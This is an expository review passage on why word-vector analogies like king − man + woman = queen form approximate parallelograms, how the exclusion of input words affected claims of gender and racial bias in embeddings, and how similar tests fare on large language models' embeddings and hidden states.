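p(w | queen) / p(w | king) = p(w | woman) / p(w | man).

In Google Books data cited by Migdał (2017), *nice* appears about twice as often with *puppy* as with *dog*, and about twice as often with *kitten* as with *cat*. Migdał calls the general assumption questionable because the ratios would have to match for every word, not just *nice*.

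Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. The standard measure here is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often w appears near x with how often it appears overall:

PMI(x, w) = log [p(w | x) / p(w)].

Suppose each word's vector lists its PMI with every context word w. Subtracting *king* from *queen* cancels p(w) and leaves the logarithm of p(w | queen) / p(w | king). If this ratio equals p(w | woman) / p(w | man) for every context word, then queen − king = woman − man, and the four vectors form a parallelogram.

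The following numbers are invented. They give how often each context word appears per 10,000 words near *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, and the last two columns are logarithms to base 2:

| Context word | man | woman | king | queen | log (woman/man) | log (queen/king) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| he | 80 | 20 | 120 | 30 | −2 | −2 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
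| hive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With only the first three context words, the two offsets are identical. Adding *hive* lowers the cosine between them to 0.82, because queen bees live in hives and kings do not. Eight words like *hive* would lower it to 0.45, about the value in the worked example for *king* and *queen*.

Levy and Goldberg proved in another 2014 paper that skip-gram with negative sampling, at its optimum, learns vectors for which the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals their PMI minus a constant. If the ratios match, queen − king and woman − man therefore have the same dot product with every context vector, so the difference between these two offsets is perpendicular to all the context vectors. If the context vectors span the whole space, that difference must be zero, and the offsets are equal.

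### Analogies without training

If the regularity is already in the counts, it should appear in vectors built without training. Levy and Goldberg built such vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They recorded which words occurred within two places of each word, treated each of the four positions as a separate context, and used the word's PMI with each context as an entry in its vector. Each vector has about 758,000 entries, on average only 1,595 of them nonzero.

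Under 3CosMul, these vectors scored about the same as word2vec on the Google set (68.2% against 66.7%) and slightly lower on the MSR set (56.8% against 59.1%). Levy and Goldberg conclude that training preserves the regularities rather than creating them.

The match is less close for individual questions. On the Google set, both kinds of vector got the same 57% of questions right, word2vec alone got another 10%, and the count-based vectors alone got another 11%. Word2vec did much better on the gender questions, 76% against 60%, so compressing the counts seems to help with gender. All these scores depend on the exclusion rule, so they are evidence that the counts hold the necessary information, but not that the offsets are parallel.

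One advantage of count-based vectors is that people can read them. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for *woman* and *queen* entry by entry to find the contexts they share. The highest-scoring ones were mostly names of historical queens, such as Estrid and Adeliza, because PMI favours rare words. When they sorted the shared contexts by frequency instead, they found *she*, *her* and a long list of common women's names. The ratio argument depends on contexts like these, which could distinguish *queen* from *king* and *woman* from *man* in a similar way.

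### When is the parallelogram exact?

In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved the GloVe paper's conjecture for skip-gram vectors, showing that the offsets are identical if and only if the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary. The proof assumes that the dot products reproduce the PMI values exactly. Real vectors can't do this, because a few hundred numbers per word are too few to reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary.

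They also offer a condition that involves only the four words themselves. It uses a shifted version of PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y together. Ethayarajh and colleagues add two assumptions, that every word is equally likely to appear near another copy of itself and that each context vector is a scaled copy of the word vector. The squared distance between two words is then a constant minus their csPMI, up to scale. Their theorem states that the offsets are identical if and only if *man* and *woman* have the same csPMI as *king* and *queen*, *man* and *king* have the same csPMI as *woman* and *queen*, and all four words lie in one plane.

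These conditions are necessary for an exact parallelogram but not sufficient. If *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (3, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0), then *man* is as far from *woman* as *king* is from *queen*, *man* is as far from *king* as *woman* is from *queen*, and all four points lie in a plane. Yet the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The proof about ratios does not have this gap.

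If csPMI matters, the offset method should do better on relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values. Across the 14 relations of the Google set, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the variance of csPMI. The gender relation goes against this trend, with the fifth-highest variance but the sixth-best accuracy, 84%. csPMI is also only loosely related to squared distance. Their correlation is 0.50, which accounts for a quarter of the variation.

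The offset method also does better on word pairs that often occur together. In the Wikipedia text that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, common countries and their capitals occur together a median of 3,436 times, and the method answers 95% of those questions correctly. Countries and their currencies occur together a median of 19 times, and it answers 9% correctly. They also measured larger errors in the dot products of rare pairs, which would distort the parallelogram.

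They attribute the success of imperfect parallelograms partly to the test, which only requires the program to find the nearest word other than the input words. This reasonably explains the accuracy figures, but it also means high accuracy is weak evidence for a theorem about exact parallelograms.

### The paraphrase account

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) starts from the idea that one set of words can paraphrase another. *King* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words found near *king* are the same as those found where *man* and *royal* appear together. The equation king - man + woman = queen can be rearranged as king + woman = queen + man, so on this account it holds when {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*queen*, *man*}.

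The link to vectors comes from independence. If *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both overall and near each context word c, then

log [p(c | king, woman) / p(c)] = PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c).

The same holds for *queen* and *man*. If the two pairs have the same neighbours, the left-hand sides are equal, so the PMI vectors of *king* and *woman* have the same sum as those of *queen* and *man*.

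Words do not occur independently, so Allen and Hospedales write out what is left over:

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error measures how far the neighbours of the two pairs differ. The dependence error measures how far the words within each pair depend on each other, and it shrinks if this dependence is similar in both pairs. The account also assumes that compressing the PMI table into short vectors roughly preserves sums, and that the necessary combinations of words occur in the text. It predicts approximate parallelograms, but not how large the errors will be.

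To measure them, Fournier and Dunbar trained 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, with settings chosen to stay close to the PMI theory. The assumption about compression held up moderately well. For the 10,000 most common words, vectors calculated from PMI had an average correlation of 0.64 with the trained ones.

A bigger problem was that only 16% of the word pairs the account needs for BATS, such as *king* with *woman*, ever appeared together within the five-word window. The vectors still performed about as well on BATS as Fournier and Dunbar expected.

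For the analogies they could check, they ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how closely each paraphrased a pair such as {*king*, *woman*}. If paraphrase explained the analogies, {*queen*, *man*} should be among the closest matches. Instead, the correct pair's average rank was between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation, and 11.9 million for male-female pairs. That is better than the 50 million expected by chance, but much too far down the list to explain why the program picks out one word. The correct pair still ranked very low when they considered only pairs containing at least one of the correct words.

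Sparse data may have made the paraphrases look worse than they are. When a context word appeared with one pair but never with the other, the logarithm was infinite, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced it with about 34.5. The average paraphrase error for male-female pairs has a length of 190, which thirty such words would be enough to produce. Two pairs that each occur only a few times could easily differ in thirty context words by chance.

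A more basic objection applies however much text there is. Skip-gram learns only from how often two words occur together, while both kinds of error depend on how often three words do. Rearranging a text could change the three-word counts, and with them the paraphrase error, without changing the two-word counts or the training objective. So paraphrase cannot be what makes the vectors line up, though it may describe what an analogy means.

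### Could someone shuffle the vectors?

Schluter concludes that analogies in such vectors arise more or less by chance, because swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would ruin the analogies without changing the average similarity within their group.

She is right that similarity within a group does not imply parallelograms. But word2vec fits the dot product of each word with each context word, not the average similarity of a group, and swapping the vectors of *Frenchman* and *Dane* would change those dot products. *Dane* would then predict *Paris* where the text has *Copenhagen*, and the training error would rise. The swap would leave the error unchanged only if the two words had the same neighbours.

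Levy and Goldberg's count-based vectors are a second answer. Each number in them corresponds to one particular neighbouring word, so the numbers can't be rearranged, yet the vectors solve about as many analogies as learned embeddings do. The co-occurrence accounts do need the ratios to match from one word pair to the next, which depends on the language and can't be guaranteed by any training objective.

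### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and Bahri derive the matching ratios from a simple model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others, so the probability of two words occurring together is a product with one factor per attribute. If two words differ only in gender, their probabilities of occurring with a given context word therefore differ by the same factor whether or not the words are royal, and the ratio condition holds exactly.

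The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each attribute contributes its own coordinate to the word vectors. With two attributes, and leaving out their different strengths, the coordinates are

man = (−1, −1), woman = (1, −1), king = (−1, 1), queen = (1, 1).

King − man + woman is (1, 1), which is exactly *queen*. This holds however strong or weak each attribute is.

Without the logarithm, the vectors also have coordinates that depend on products of attributes. Multiplying gender by royalty gives 1 for *man*, −1 for *woman*, −1 for *king* and 1 for *queen*. Along this coordinate, woman − man is −2 and queen − king is 2, so the offsets point in opposite directions. The parallelogram then holds only approximately, and only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few enough dimensions to leave out the product coordinates. On Wikipedia, vectors built from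 logarithms did better than those built from raw ratios, as the model predicts.

The model unrealistically assumes a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and Bahri tested whether the analogies would still work with words missing and noise added. With 12 attributes, they kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, and the analogies still worked well. They also deleted every co-occurrence between paired words, such as *king* with *queen*, from the Wikipedia table, and accuracy barely fell. The gender direction depends on how all the masculine and feminine words relate to the rest of the vocabulary, and the deleted entries are a tiny part of that data.

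Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this approach to attributes that vary continuously. They use an earlier result that word2vec learns the strongest patterns, or leading eigenvectors, of a table of values close to PMI. If how often two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the months' vectors form a circle. They found this circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

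In the plane of the circle of months, the step from March to April points the opposite way from the step from September to October, although both pairs are one month apart. The theory that predicts parallel offsets for gender therefore also predicts that some regular relations will not have them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the eigenvector approach to categories and subcategories. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) takes all its word vectors from eigenvectors instead of word2vec training.

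### Parallelograms from exact readouts

In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) derives parallelograms without using any text. Quigley starts with a list of facts about entities, such as which of four people write and which are published, with one person for each combination. Quigley then looks for a vector for each entity such that a fixed linear formula for each property returns exactly 1 if the property is true of that entity and 0 if it is false. With as few dimensions as possible, the four people's vectors must form a parallelogram. The same would apply to *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* if the properties were being female and being royal.

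Trained vectors do not meet this condition. Quigley tested 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors on properties of everyday concepts and on categories of nouns, allowing each formula to include a constant. On a scale where 0 is an exact readout and 1 is no better than a constant guess, the median error ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, and no property scored below 0.25. A simple classifier still separated words with a property from those without it very well, with a median area under the curve of at least 0.95. Like the success of LRCos, this suggests that words separate by property much more reliably than they form parallelograms. Quigley defers to the co-occurrence accounts to explain the analogies in trained vectors.

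### Do these accounts fit the measured offsets?

| Account | Main assumption | Parallelograms |
|---|---|---|
| Matching ratios (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Ratios match for every context word, and dot products reproduce PMI exactly | Exact |
| Paraphrase (Allen and Hospedales) | Both pairs have the same neighbours and similar dependence | Approximate, by an unspecified amount |
| Attributes, with logarithms (Korchinski and Bahri) | Each attribute affects neighbours independently | Exact, or nearly so with noise |
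| Attributes, without logarithms (Korchinski and Bahri) | Attributes are also weak and similar in strength, and vectors are short | Approximate |
| Exact readout (Quigley) | Fixed formulas return every property exactly, with the fewest possible dimensions | Exact |

The measured offsets rule out exact parallelograms, since even the offsets for plainly gendered pairs have an average cosine of only about 0.5. Approximate parallelograms fit the measurements better, but mostly because the accounts that predict them don't specify how closely the offsets should align.

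Random noise might explain part of the shortfall. In Korchinski and Bahri's model, independent noise starts to spoil analogies when the number of dimensions reaches roughly the square root of the vocabulary size, divided by the size of the noise. For 100,000 words and noise of about 1, that is around 300 dimensions, a common length for word vectors.

The independence assumption is probably also wrong in systematic ways. *Hive* is common near *queen* but not near *woman* or *king*, so it depends on a combination of feminine and royal that the model does not allow. Korchinski and Bahri mention words with several meanings, such as *bank*, as a limitation. More text would reduce random noise, but *hive* would still be common near *queen*.

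The ratio argument does better at explaining why some relations have more parallel offsets than others. Levy and Goldberg point out that a few common words mark the difference between *walk* and *walking*. *Will* comes before *walk*, and forms of *be* come before *walking*. The same words do this for almost every verb, so the ratios should be similar from pair to pair, and inflection does have the most parallel offsets. English pronouns mark gender in a similar way. Synonyms have no such markers, and the dictionary relations, which include synonymy, have the least parallel offsets.

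## What did the exclusion rule do to claims about social bias?

The exclusion rule prevents software from answering *doctor* to the question "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?" The stereotyped answers that made such questions famous are therefore weak evidence of bias. Removing the rule doesn't show whether the vectors are biased, because the software then tends to answer *doctor* regardless of what they contain about gender.

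### From *queen* to *homemaker*

Three years after the king example appeared, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to look for stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* reported that the arithmetic, applied to the Google News vectors, completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker* and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with *nurse*. Kai-Wei Chang, a coauthor, lists the paper among the ten most cited from that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

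Bolukbasi and colleagues printed their title example as man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker. This means only that *homemaker* was the best answer after the program excluded *computer programmer*. They disclose in their appendix that the word closest to the sum is often the source word, and that the standard method excludes it for that reason.

Nissim and colleagues tested the same vectors on three well-known analogy questions, first with the usual restrictions and then without them. The offset method and 3CosMul gave identical answers, so they share columns here. Bolukbasi and colleagues designed the pair formula, which is a different method.

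| Question | Offset method and 3CosMul, with the rule | Without the rule | Pair formula, original settings | Pair formula, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | none | schoolteacher |

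People often quote the first question with the answer *nurse*, but that answer comes from asking about *he* and *she*. None of the methods here gives *nurse* for the first question, even with the exclusion rule.

Nissim and colleagues argue that if *doctor* is the unbiased answer and the software can't return it, "such a query should not be asked". They also ask what other answer would count as unbiased. The Google set has one correct answer per question, but nobody has defined one for *woman* and *doctor*. The relation between the two words is also unclear, since gynecologists are doctors whose patients are women. When they replaced *woman* with *dog*, the program returned *veterinarian*, so the question may concern a doctor's patients as much as the doctor.

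### A formula that looks for pairs

For most of their examples, Bolukbasi and colleagues did not choose a word like *doctor* in advance. They gave the program only *she* and *he* and had it search for pairs of words x and y with a parallel offset:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold δ, set to 1, stops the program from pairing unrelated words. For vectors of length one, this means x and y must be within 60 degrees of each other. Nissim and colleagues say this method of generating pairs leaves less room for a researcher's expectations, because nobody has to pick a loaded word to start from.

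The formula cannot represent the absence of a difference. If x and y are both *doctor*, then x − y is zero and has no direction, so the cosine is undefined. In practice the software gives the pair a score of 0, so any pair with a positive score ranks above it. With the offset method, a programmer can restore the missing answer by deleting a line of code, but here the formula itself rules that answer out.

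Ten US crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least five of the ten called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as *queen* and *king*, and stereotyped in 29 cases, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*. Those 29 pairs are 19% of the list, but this figure does not measure the share of neutral words that carry a stereotype, because the search selected the pairs that differ most clearly along *she* − *he* and left out words that do not differ.

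The threshold removes words that are too far from the source word. In the first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues mistakenly wrote that it removes words too similar to the source word, and said this was why *brilliant*, rather than *magnificent*, came out as the male counterpart of *lovely*. They corrected the description in the published version. *Brilliant* ranked only tenth under the offset method, but the pair formula ranks words by direction, so there is no reason to expect the same order.

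### How a vocabulary cutoff removed *gynecologist*

Bolukbasi and colleagues also limited the search to the 50,000 most frequent entries, then dropped those with capitals, digits or punctuation and those of 20 characters or more, leaving 26,377 words and phrases. *Gynecologist* ranks 51,839th by frequency and *computer programmer* 57,255th, so both were excluded. The pair search therefore could not have found the example in the paper's title, which came from the offset method.

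Nissim and colleagues varied the cutoff and the threshold for man : doctor :: woman : ?, with these results:

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
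| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

At the original threshold of 1, the answer changes from *nurse* to *midwife* to *gynecologist* as the vocabulary grows, even though the vectors stay the same. With 50,000 words, a slightly stricter threshold would have produced *doctors*, which doesn't express a stereotype. No set of correct answers exists for tuning these settings, and Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 50,000 words.

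Some of the changes in the earlier table come from the cutoff, not the exclusion rule. The pair formula's answer changed from *midwife* to *gynecologist* because the larger vocabulary contains *gynecologist*, and the formula found nothing for *computer programmer* because that phrase was missing.

### A question asked backwards

In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended this work from gender to race and religion. They trained five sets of word2vec vectors on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of their analogies in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

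For the example in their title, Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to what?" Nissim and colleagues discovered, and confirmed with them, that they had mistakenly asked "*caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to what?" *Police* was therefore the answer for *black*, the opposite of what Manzini and colleagues reported. They had still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis because they looked through a list of top answers instead of taking the first. Their method is not a good test for stereotypes, since it yielded a plausible one even when the question was backwards.

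Manzini and colleagues corrected the question in later versions and added safeguards. They kept only analogies that appeared in all five sets of vectors and that also worked in reverse, meaning that the original word came back among the top ten candidates. Nissim and colleagues then looked up where the reported answers ranked in those five sets, using the offset method without the exclusion rule. These are some of the average positions:

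| Question | Reported answer | Average position | Version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| caucasian : lawful :: black : ? | criminal | 2.0 | second |
| jew : liberal :: christian : ? | conservative | 2.0 | second |
| muslim : regressive :: christian : ? | conservative | 9.2 | second |
| black : homeless :: caucasian : ? | servicemen | 211.6 | third |
| christian : familial :: muslim : ? | warzone | 7,172 | third |

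A position of 2 is less serious than it looks, because the source word usually comes first and standard software would have skipped it and returned the second word. But three of the six answers in the second version were further down, and four of the six in the third version were outside the top ten. Manzini and colleagues didn't make clear which formula they had used. Nissim and colleagues tried three and reported the one that came closest, so a difference in method may account for some of the worst positions.

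Even the second-ranked answers may have little to do with race or religion. On the first list, *defamation* and *libel* follow *lawful* and *criminal*, which suggests that *criminal* is there as a legal term close to *lawful*. Likewise, *conservative* is an obvious neighbour of *liberal*. Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline, which ignores the offset, could check both explanations.

### Is the answer *doctor* evidence of fairness?

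When the program may return input words, it completes "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?" with *doctor*. This doesn't show that the vectors represent men and women alike, just as the program's answer of *king* to the king question doesn't show that they represent kings and queens alike.

The gender questions in the Google set are a useful control because the right answer always differs from the source word. In the first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues reported that accuracy on these questions fell from 85% to 33% without the rule. So in about half of them, an input word such as *brother* outranked the feminine or masculine counterpart that the program finds with the rule, such as *sister*. *Doctor* can certainly outrank *nurse* in the same way.

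The *Demo* for Responsibly, a software toolkit for auditing bias, includes a warning that the pair formula may introduce "fake" bias. It also offers a stricter option based on the criticism by Nissim and colleagues. For each pair, the program runs the unrestricted query in both directions, and the pair passes only if each word leads to the other. Of the ten pairs in the printed example, which included *female* and *male*, only *females* and *males* passed.

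The halfway condition from the king example explains why. If the pair is d apart and its offset has a cosine of s with *she* − *he*, then *she* − *he* must be longer than d / (2s) for the target to beat the source word. Responsibly lists d and s for each pair, and its other figures imply that *she* − *he* is 0.88 long:

| Pair | Distance d | Cosine s | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| females, males | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
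| female, male | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| nurses, doctors | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.78 |
| designer, architect | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

*Females* and *males* barely pass. For *nurses* to rank above *doctors*, the offset would have to be twice as long, or, at the same angle, the two words would need a cosine above 0.9. Even *king* and *kings* reach only 0.71. Stereotyped pairs like *nurses* and *doctors* have practically no chance of passing, however consistently the vectors associate nursing with women.

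The restricted query therefore cannot return the answer that would indicate no bias, while the unrestricted query returns it almost automatically. A query is informative about bias only if biased and unbiased vectors would probably produce different answers.

### Evidence that does not depend on the rule

Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors contain human biases and that the field should address them. They object to using analogies to measure those biases, because they think analogies may have exaggerated some and hidden others. They thank Manzini, Chang and Adam Kalai, another author of the 2016 paper, for exchanging ideas. Neither of the criticised groups appears to have published a reply.

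The 2016 paper contains better evidence of social bias than the analogy in its title. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation lies along *she* − *he* and asked crowd workers whether people stereotype that occupation as female or male. The correlation between the two was 0.51. It could have been zero, and excluding input words does not affect it. The positions of occupations also agreed closely between the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web pages, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not limited to one set of vectors.

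They also averaged the absolute value of the cosine between each of 327 occupations and a gender direction, and got 0.08. Because absolute values cannot cancel out, this average would be above zero even for unbiased vectors. For random directions in 300 dimensions it would be about 0.05, which makes 0.08 less striking than it first appears.

They also removed the gender component from words that should be neutral. This changed the answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" from *nurse* to *physician*. The exclusion rule applied both times, so it alone does not force a stereotyped answer. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, but the procedure almost guarantees a fall because two neutral words no longer differ along *she* − *he*, so a pair of them scores zero.

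Reversing the question is a simple test that works with or without the rule. If the vectors did not link medical words to gender, then man : doctor :: woman : ? and woman : doctor :: man : ? should produce much the same list of candidates. In the first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues printed the top ten for each. *Doctor* comes first on both, and these are the other nine:

| Asked about *woman* | Asked about *man* |
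|---|---|
| gynecologist | physician |
| nurse | doctors |
| doctors | surgeon |
| physician | dentist |
| pediatrician | cardiologist |
| nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| ob-gyn | urologist |
| midwife | Doctor |

Only *doctors* and *physician* appear on both lists. *Gynecologist*, *obstetrician*, *ob-gyn* and *midwife* may be on the women's list because their patients are women. That explanation doesn't work for *nurse* and *nurse practitioner*, or for the surgeons and heart specialists on the men's list.

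## Do the same problems appear in large language models?

Large language models show similar problems when researchers repeat the "king minus man plus woman" arithmetic on their raw vectors. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the word nearest to the result is correct 47% of the time, and for some relations the wrong answers are often input words. Filtering out information such as spelling raises the score to 80%. Other researchers look for a gender direction without searching for a nearest word, so they don't need to exclude the input words. But they mostly compare true pairs with random words, which cannot show whether *queen* belongs with *king* specifically or only with feminine words.

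### Where a language model keeps its word vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table of input embeddings, which, like word2vec, holds one fixed vector per token. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, with attention heads in each layer bringing in information from earlier tokens. The resulting vectors, called hidden states, depend on context, so *bank* has a different hidden state after "sitting on the grassy" than after "stopped at the".

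The output side has its own vectors. To predict the next token, the model compares the final hidden state with an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. If λ(x) is the final hidden state after text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ_z exp(λ(x) · γ(z)),

where z runs over all tokens. This is the skip-gram formula with a hidden state in place of the word's input vector. A test of king − man + woman can use any of the three kinds of vector, and the results need not agree.

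### Input embeddings mix gender with spelling

Fournier and colleagues, who tested the input embeddings of BERT and GPT-2 with and without the exclusion rule, also compared true pairs with shuffled ones:

| Vectors | Measure | Inflection | Word formation | Dictionary relations | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Offset concentration | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.151 |
| BERT | Pairing consistency | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.569 |
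| GPT-2 | Offset concentration | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| GPT-2 | Pairing consistency | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.513 |

BERT's consistency on inflection is almost as high as word2vec's (0.851), although its unrestricted score is close to zero. The true offsets are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, but not parallel enough to stop the source word from being the nearest word to the result. GPT-2's consistency on world knowledge is barely above the chance level of 0.5. The model may still encode information about capitals, because the input embeddings are only the starting point for its layers.

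*ICA Lens* offers one reason why such offsets are not parallel. It uses independent component analysis (ICA) to search for directions along which most tokens have values near zero and a few have very large ones. These directions are often easy to interpret, and people label them by looking at the tokens with the largest values. The study applied ICA to all 248,320 input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open model from Alibaba, and listed the five strongest components for each of several familiar words.

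*King* and *queen* share a component labelled "Royal". *Queen* also has "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while *king* has "Letter K", a component for word form and another for common tokens. *Father* and *mother* share "Parent", but *mother* also has "Birth, Pregnancy". *Actress* has "Woman, Female" among its strongest components, but the strongest components of *actor* include no male counterpart.

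A toy example shows what the letters do to the arithmetic. Suppose all components are perpendicular and equally strong:

king = royal + K

queen = royal + female + Q

man = person + M

woman = person + female + W.

Then king − man + woman = royal + female + K + W − M. This sum has a cosine of 0.63 with *king* and 0.52 with *queen*, so the unrestricted test returns *king*. The offsets woman − man and queen − king are 71 degrees apart, although both contain the same gender component. If the word-specific terms, written as single letters, are removed from every word, the sum is exactly *queen*.

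Real components vary in strength, so this only illustrates the mechanism. *ICA Lens* doesn't run a nearest-word test or compare true pairs with wrong ones. It also shows only five components per word, so *king* may have a male component further down its list.

### Arithmetic on hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to remove this kind of interference from hidden states. Their earlier work had identified two kinds of attention heads that Llama-2-7B uses to copy text. Concept heads copy the meaning of a word and token heads copy its exact form. Each head h reads a hidden state through one matrix, V, and writes its result through another, O. Adding up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads gives a single filter:

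L = Σₕ OₕVₕ.

Multiplying a hidden state by L, which is a sum over the concept heads, keeps mainly the information those heads would pass on. Taking the same sum over the token heads gives a matrix that picks out spelling and word form instead.

For each relation in the Google set, they put the same phrase before every word, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries, and took the hidden state of the last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China, for example, and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest word. Raw hidden states gave 47% accuracy and the concept filter gave 80%. They report no other accuracies as numbers and don't specify which relations these two cover.

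In their plots, the concept filter did best on capitals and on the family words that make up the gender relation. On capitals, it matched the accuracy the model reached with five examples in its prompt. The token filter did best on most changes of word form, such as *code* and *coding*. Either filter worked for plural nouns, but only the token filter worked for verb forms such as *search* and *searches*. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither filter beat a control that added up all the attention heads.

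Opposites did badly, as expected, because a single offset would have to lead from *possible* to *impossible* and back, which would require the two words to have the same vector.

Feucht and colleagues allowed input words as answers, and on relations such as present participles, the wrong answers were often input words. An 80% score is more impressive under this rule than it would be if input words were excluded, because the right word has to outrank them. The filter also came from attention heads chosen for copying text, not for solving analogies, so the researchers did not tune it to the test.

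The test is much easier, though, because the candidates are only the words that appear in the relation. The 23 gender pairs supply at most 46 candidates, and neither *kings* nor *monarch* is among them. The 47% is therefore not comparable with the 21% that Google News vectors scored on the Google set without the exclusion rule, where hundreds of thousands of words or more were candidates.

They also did not run a nearest-neighbour baseline or shuffle the pairs. With *kings* excluded, *queen* may well be the word nearest to *king* before any arithmetic, and the same may hold for many other pairs. The improvement from 47% to 80% is still informative because both scores come from the same questions and candidates. It fits the toy example, in which the gender component was present but hidden by unrelated differences.

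### Do people's analogies form parallelograms?

The parallelogram comes from a 1973 theory by the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson, who proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that people solve an analogy by completing a parallelogram. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) used modern word vectors to test this theory against people's judgments. It fitted some relations better than others, and they argued that the geometry of vector spaces limits how well it can fit.

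In 2020, the same three researchers studied the answers people give when they complete analogies themselves. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but the nearest-neighbour rule did better across all answers.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suspected that people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma-3-27B, and collected 203,040 answers. They then asked 390 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well human and model answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models scored higher than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. Most of that advantage came from a long tail of weak human answers, and it largely disappeared when they compared only the most common answers.

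To see which rule predicts the answers, they ranked 2,196,015 words in GloVe's vocabulary for each problem and looked up where the actual answers fell:

| Rule | Human answers in the top 0.1% | Model answers in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity to the source word | 84% | 89% |

The nearest-neighbour rule again did better overall, for both model and human answers. But the top 0.1% is a lenient cutoff, since it contains about 2,200 words. Near the top of the ranking in the original GloVe vectors, the parallelogram captured more answers than the nearest-neighbour rule, down to rank 33 for human answers and rank 80 for model answers.

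The ranking covers the full vocabulary, so the input words were apparently allowed. Allowing them makes almost no difference to a target of 2,200 words, but it matters a lot for which word ranks first. The parallelogram method ranked the human answer first only 4.8% of the time, and the source word probably ranked first in many of the other cases.

People do not necessarily produce the kinds of answers they rate highly. Liu and colleagues measured how parallel each answer's offset was to the example's offset. People tended to rate the models higher where the models' answers were more parallel than the human ones. Greater similarity to the source word did not help, and in the main analysis it slightly lowered the models' advantage. This is some of the better evidence that parallel offsets reflect a relation that people recognise, because closeness alone does not explain the ratings.

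The effect is small. Across individual answers, parallel offsets and ratings had a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether an answer of the right general kind, such as any feminine word, would do as well as the matching one.

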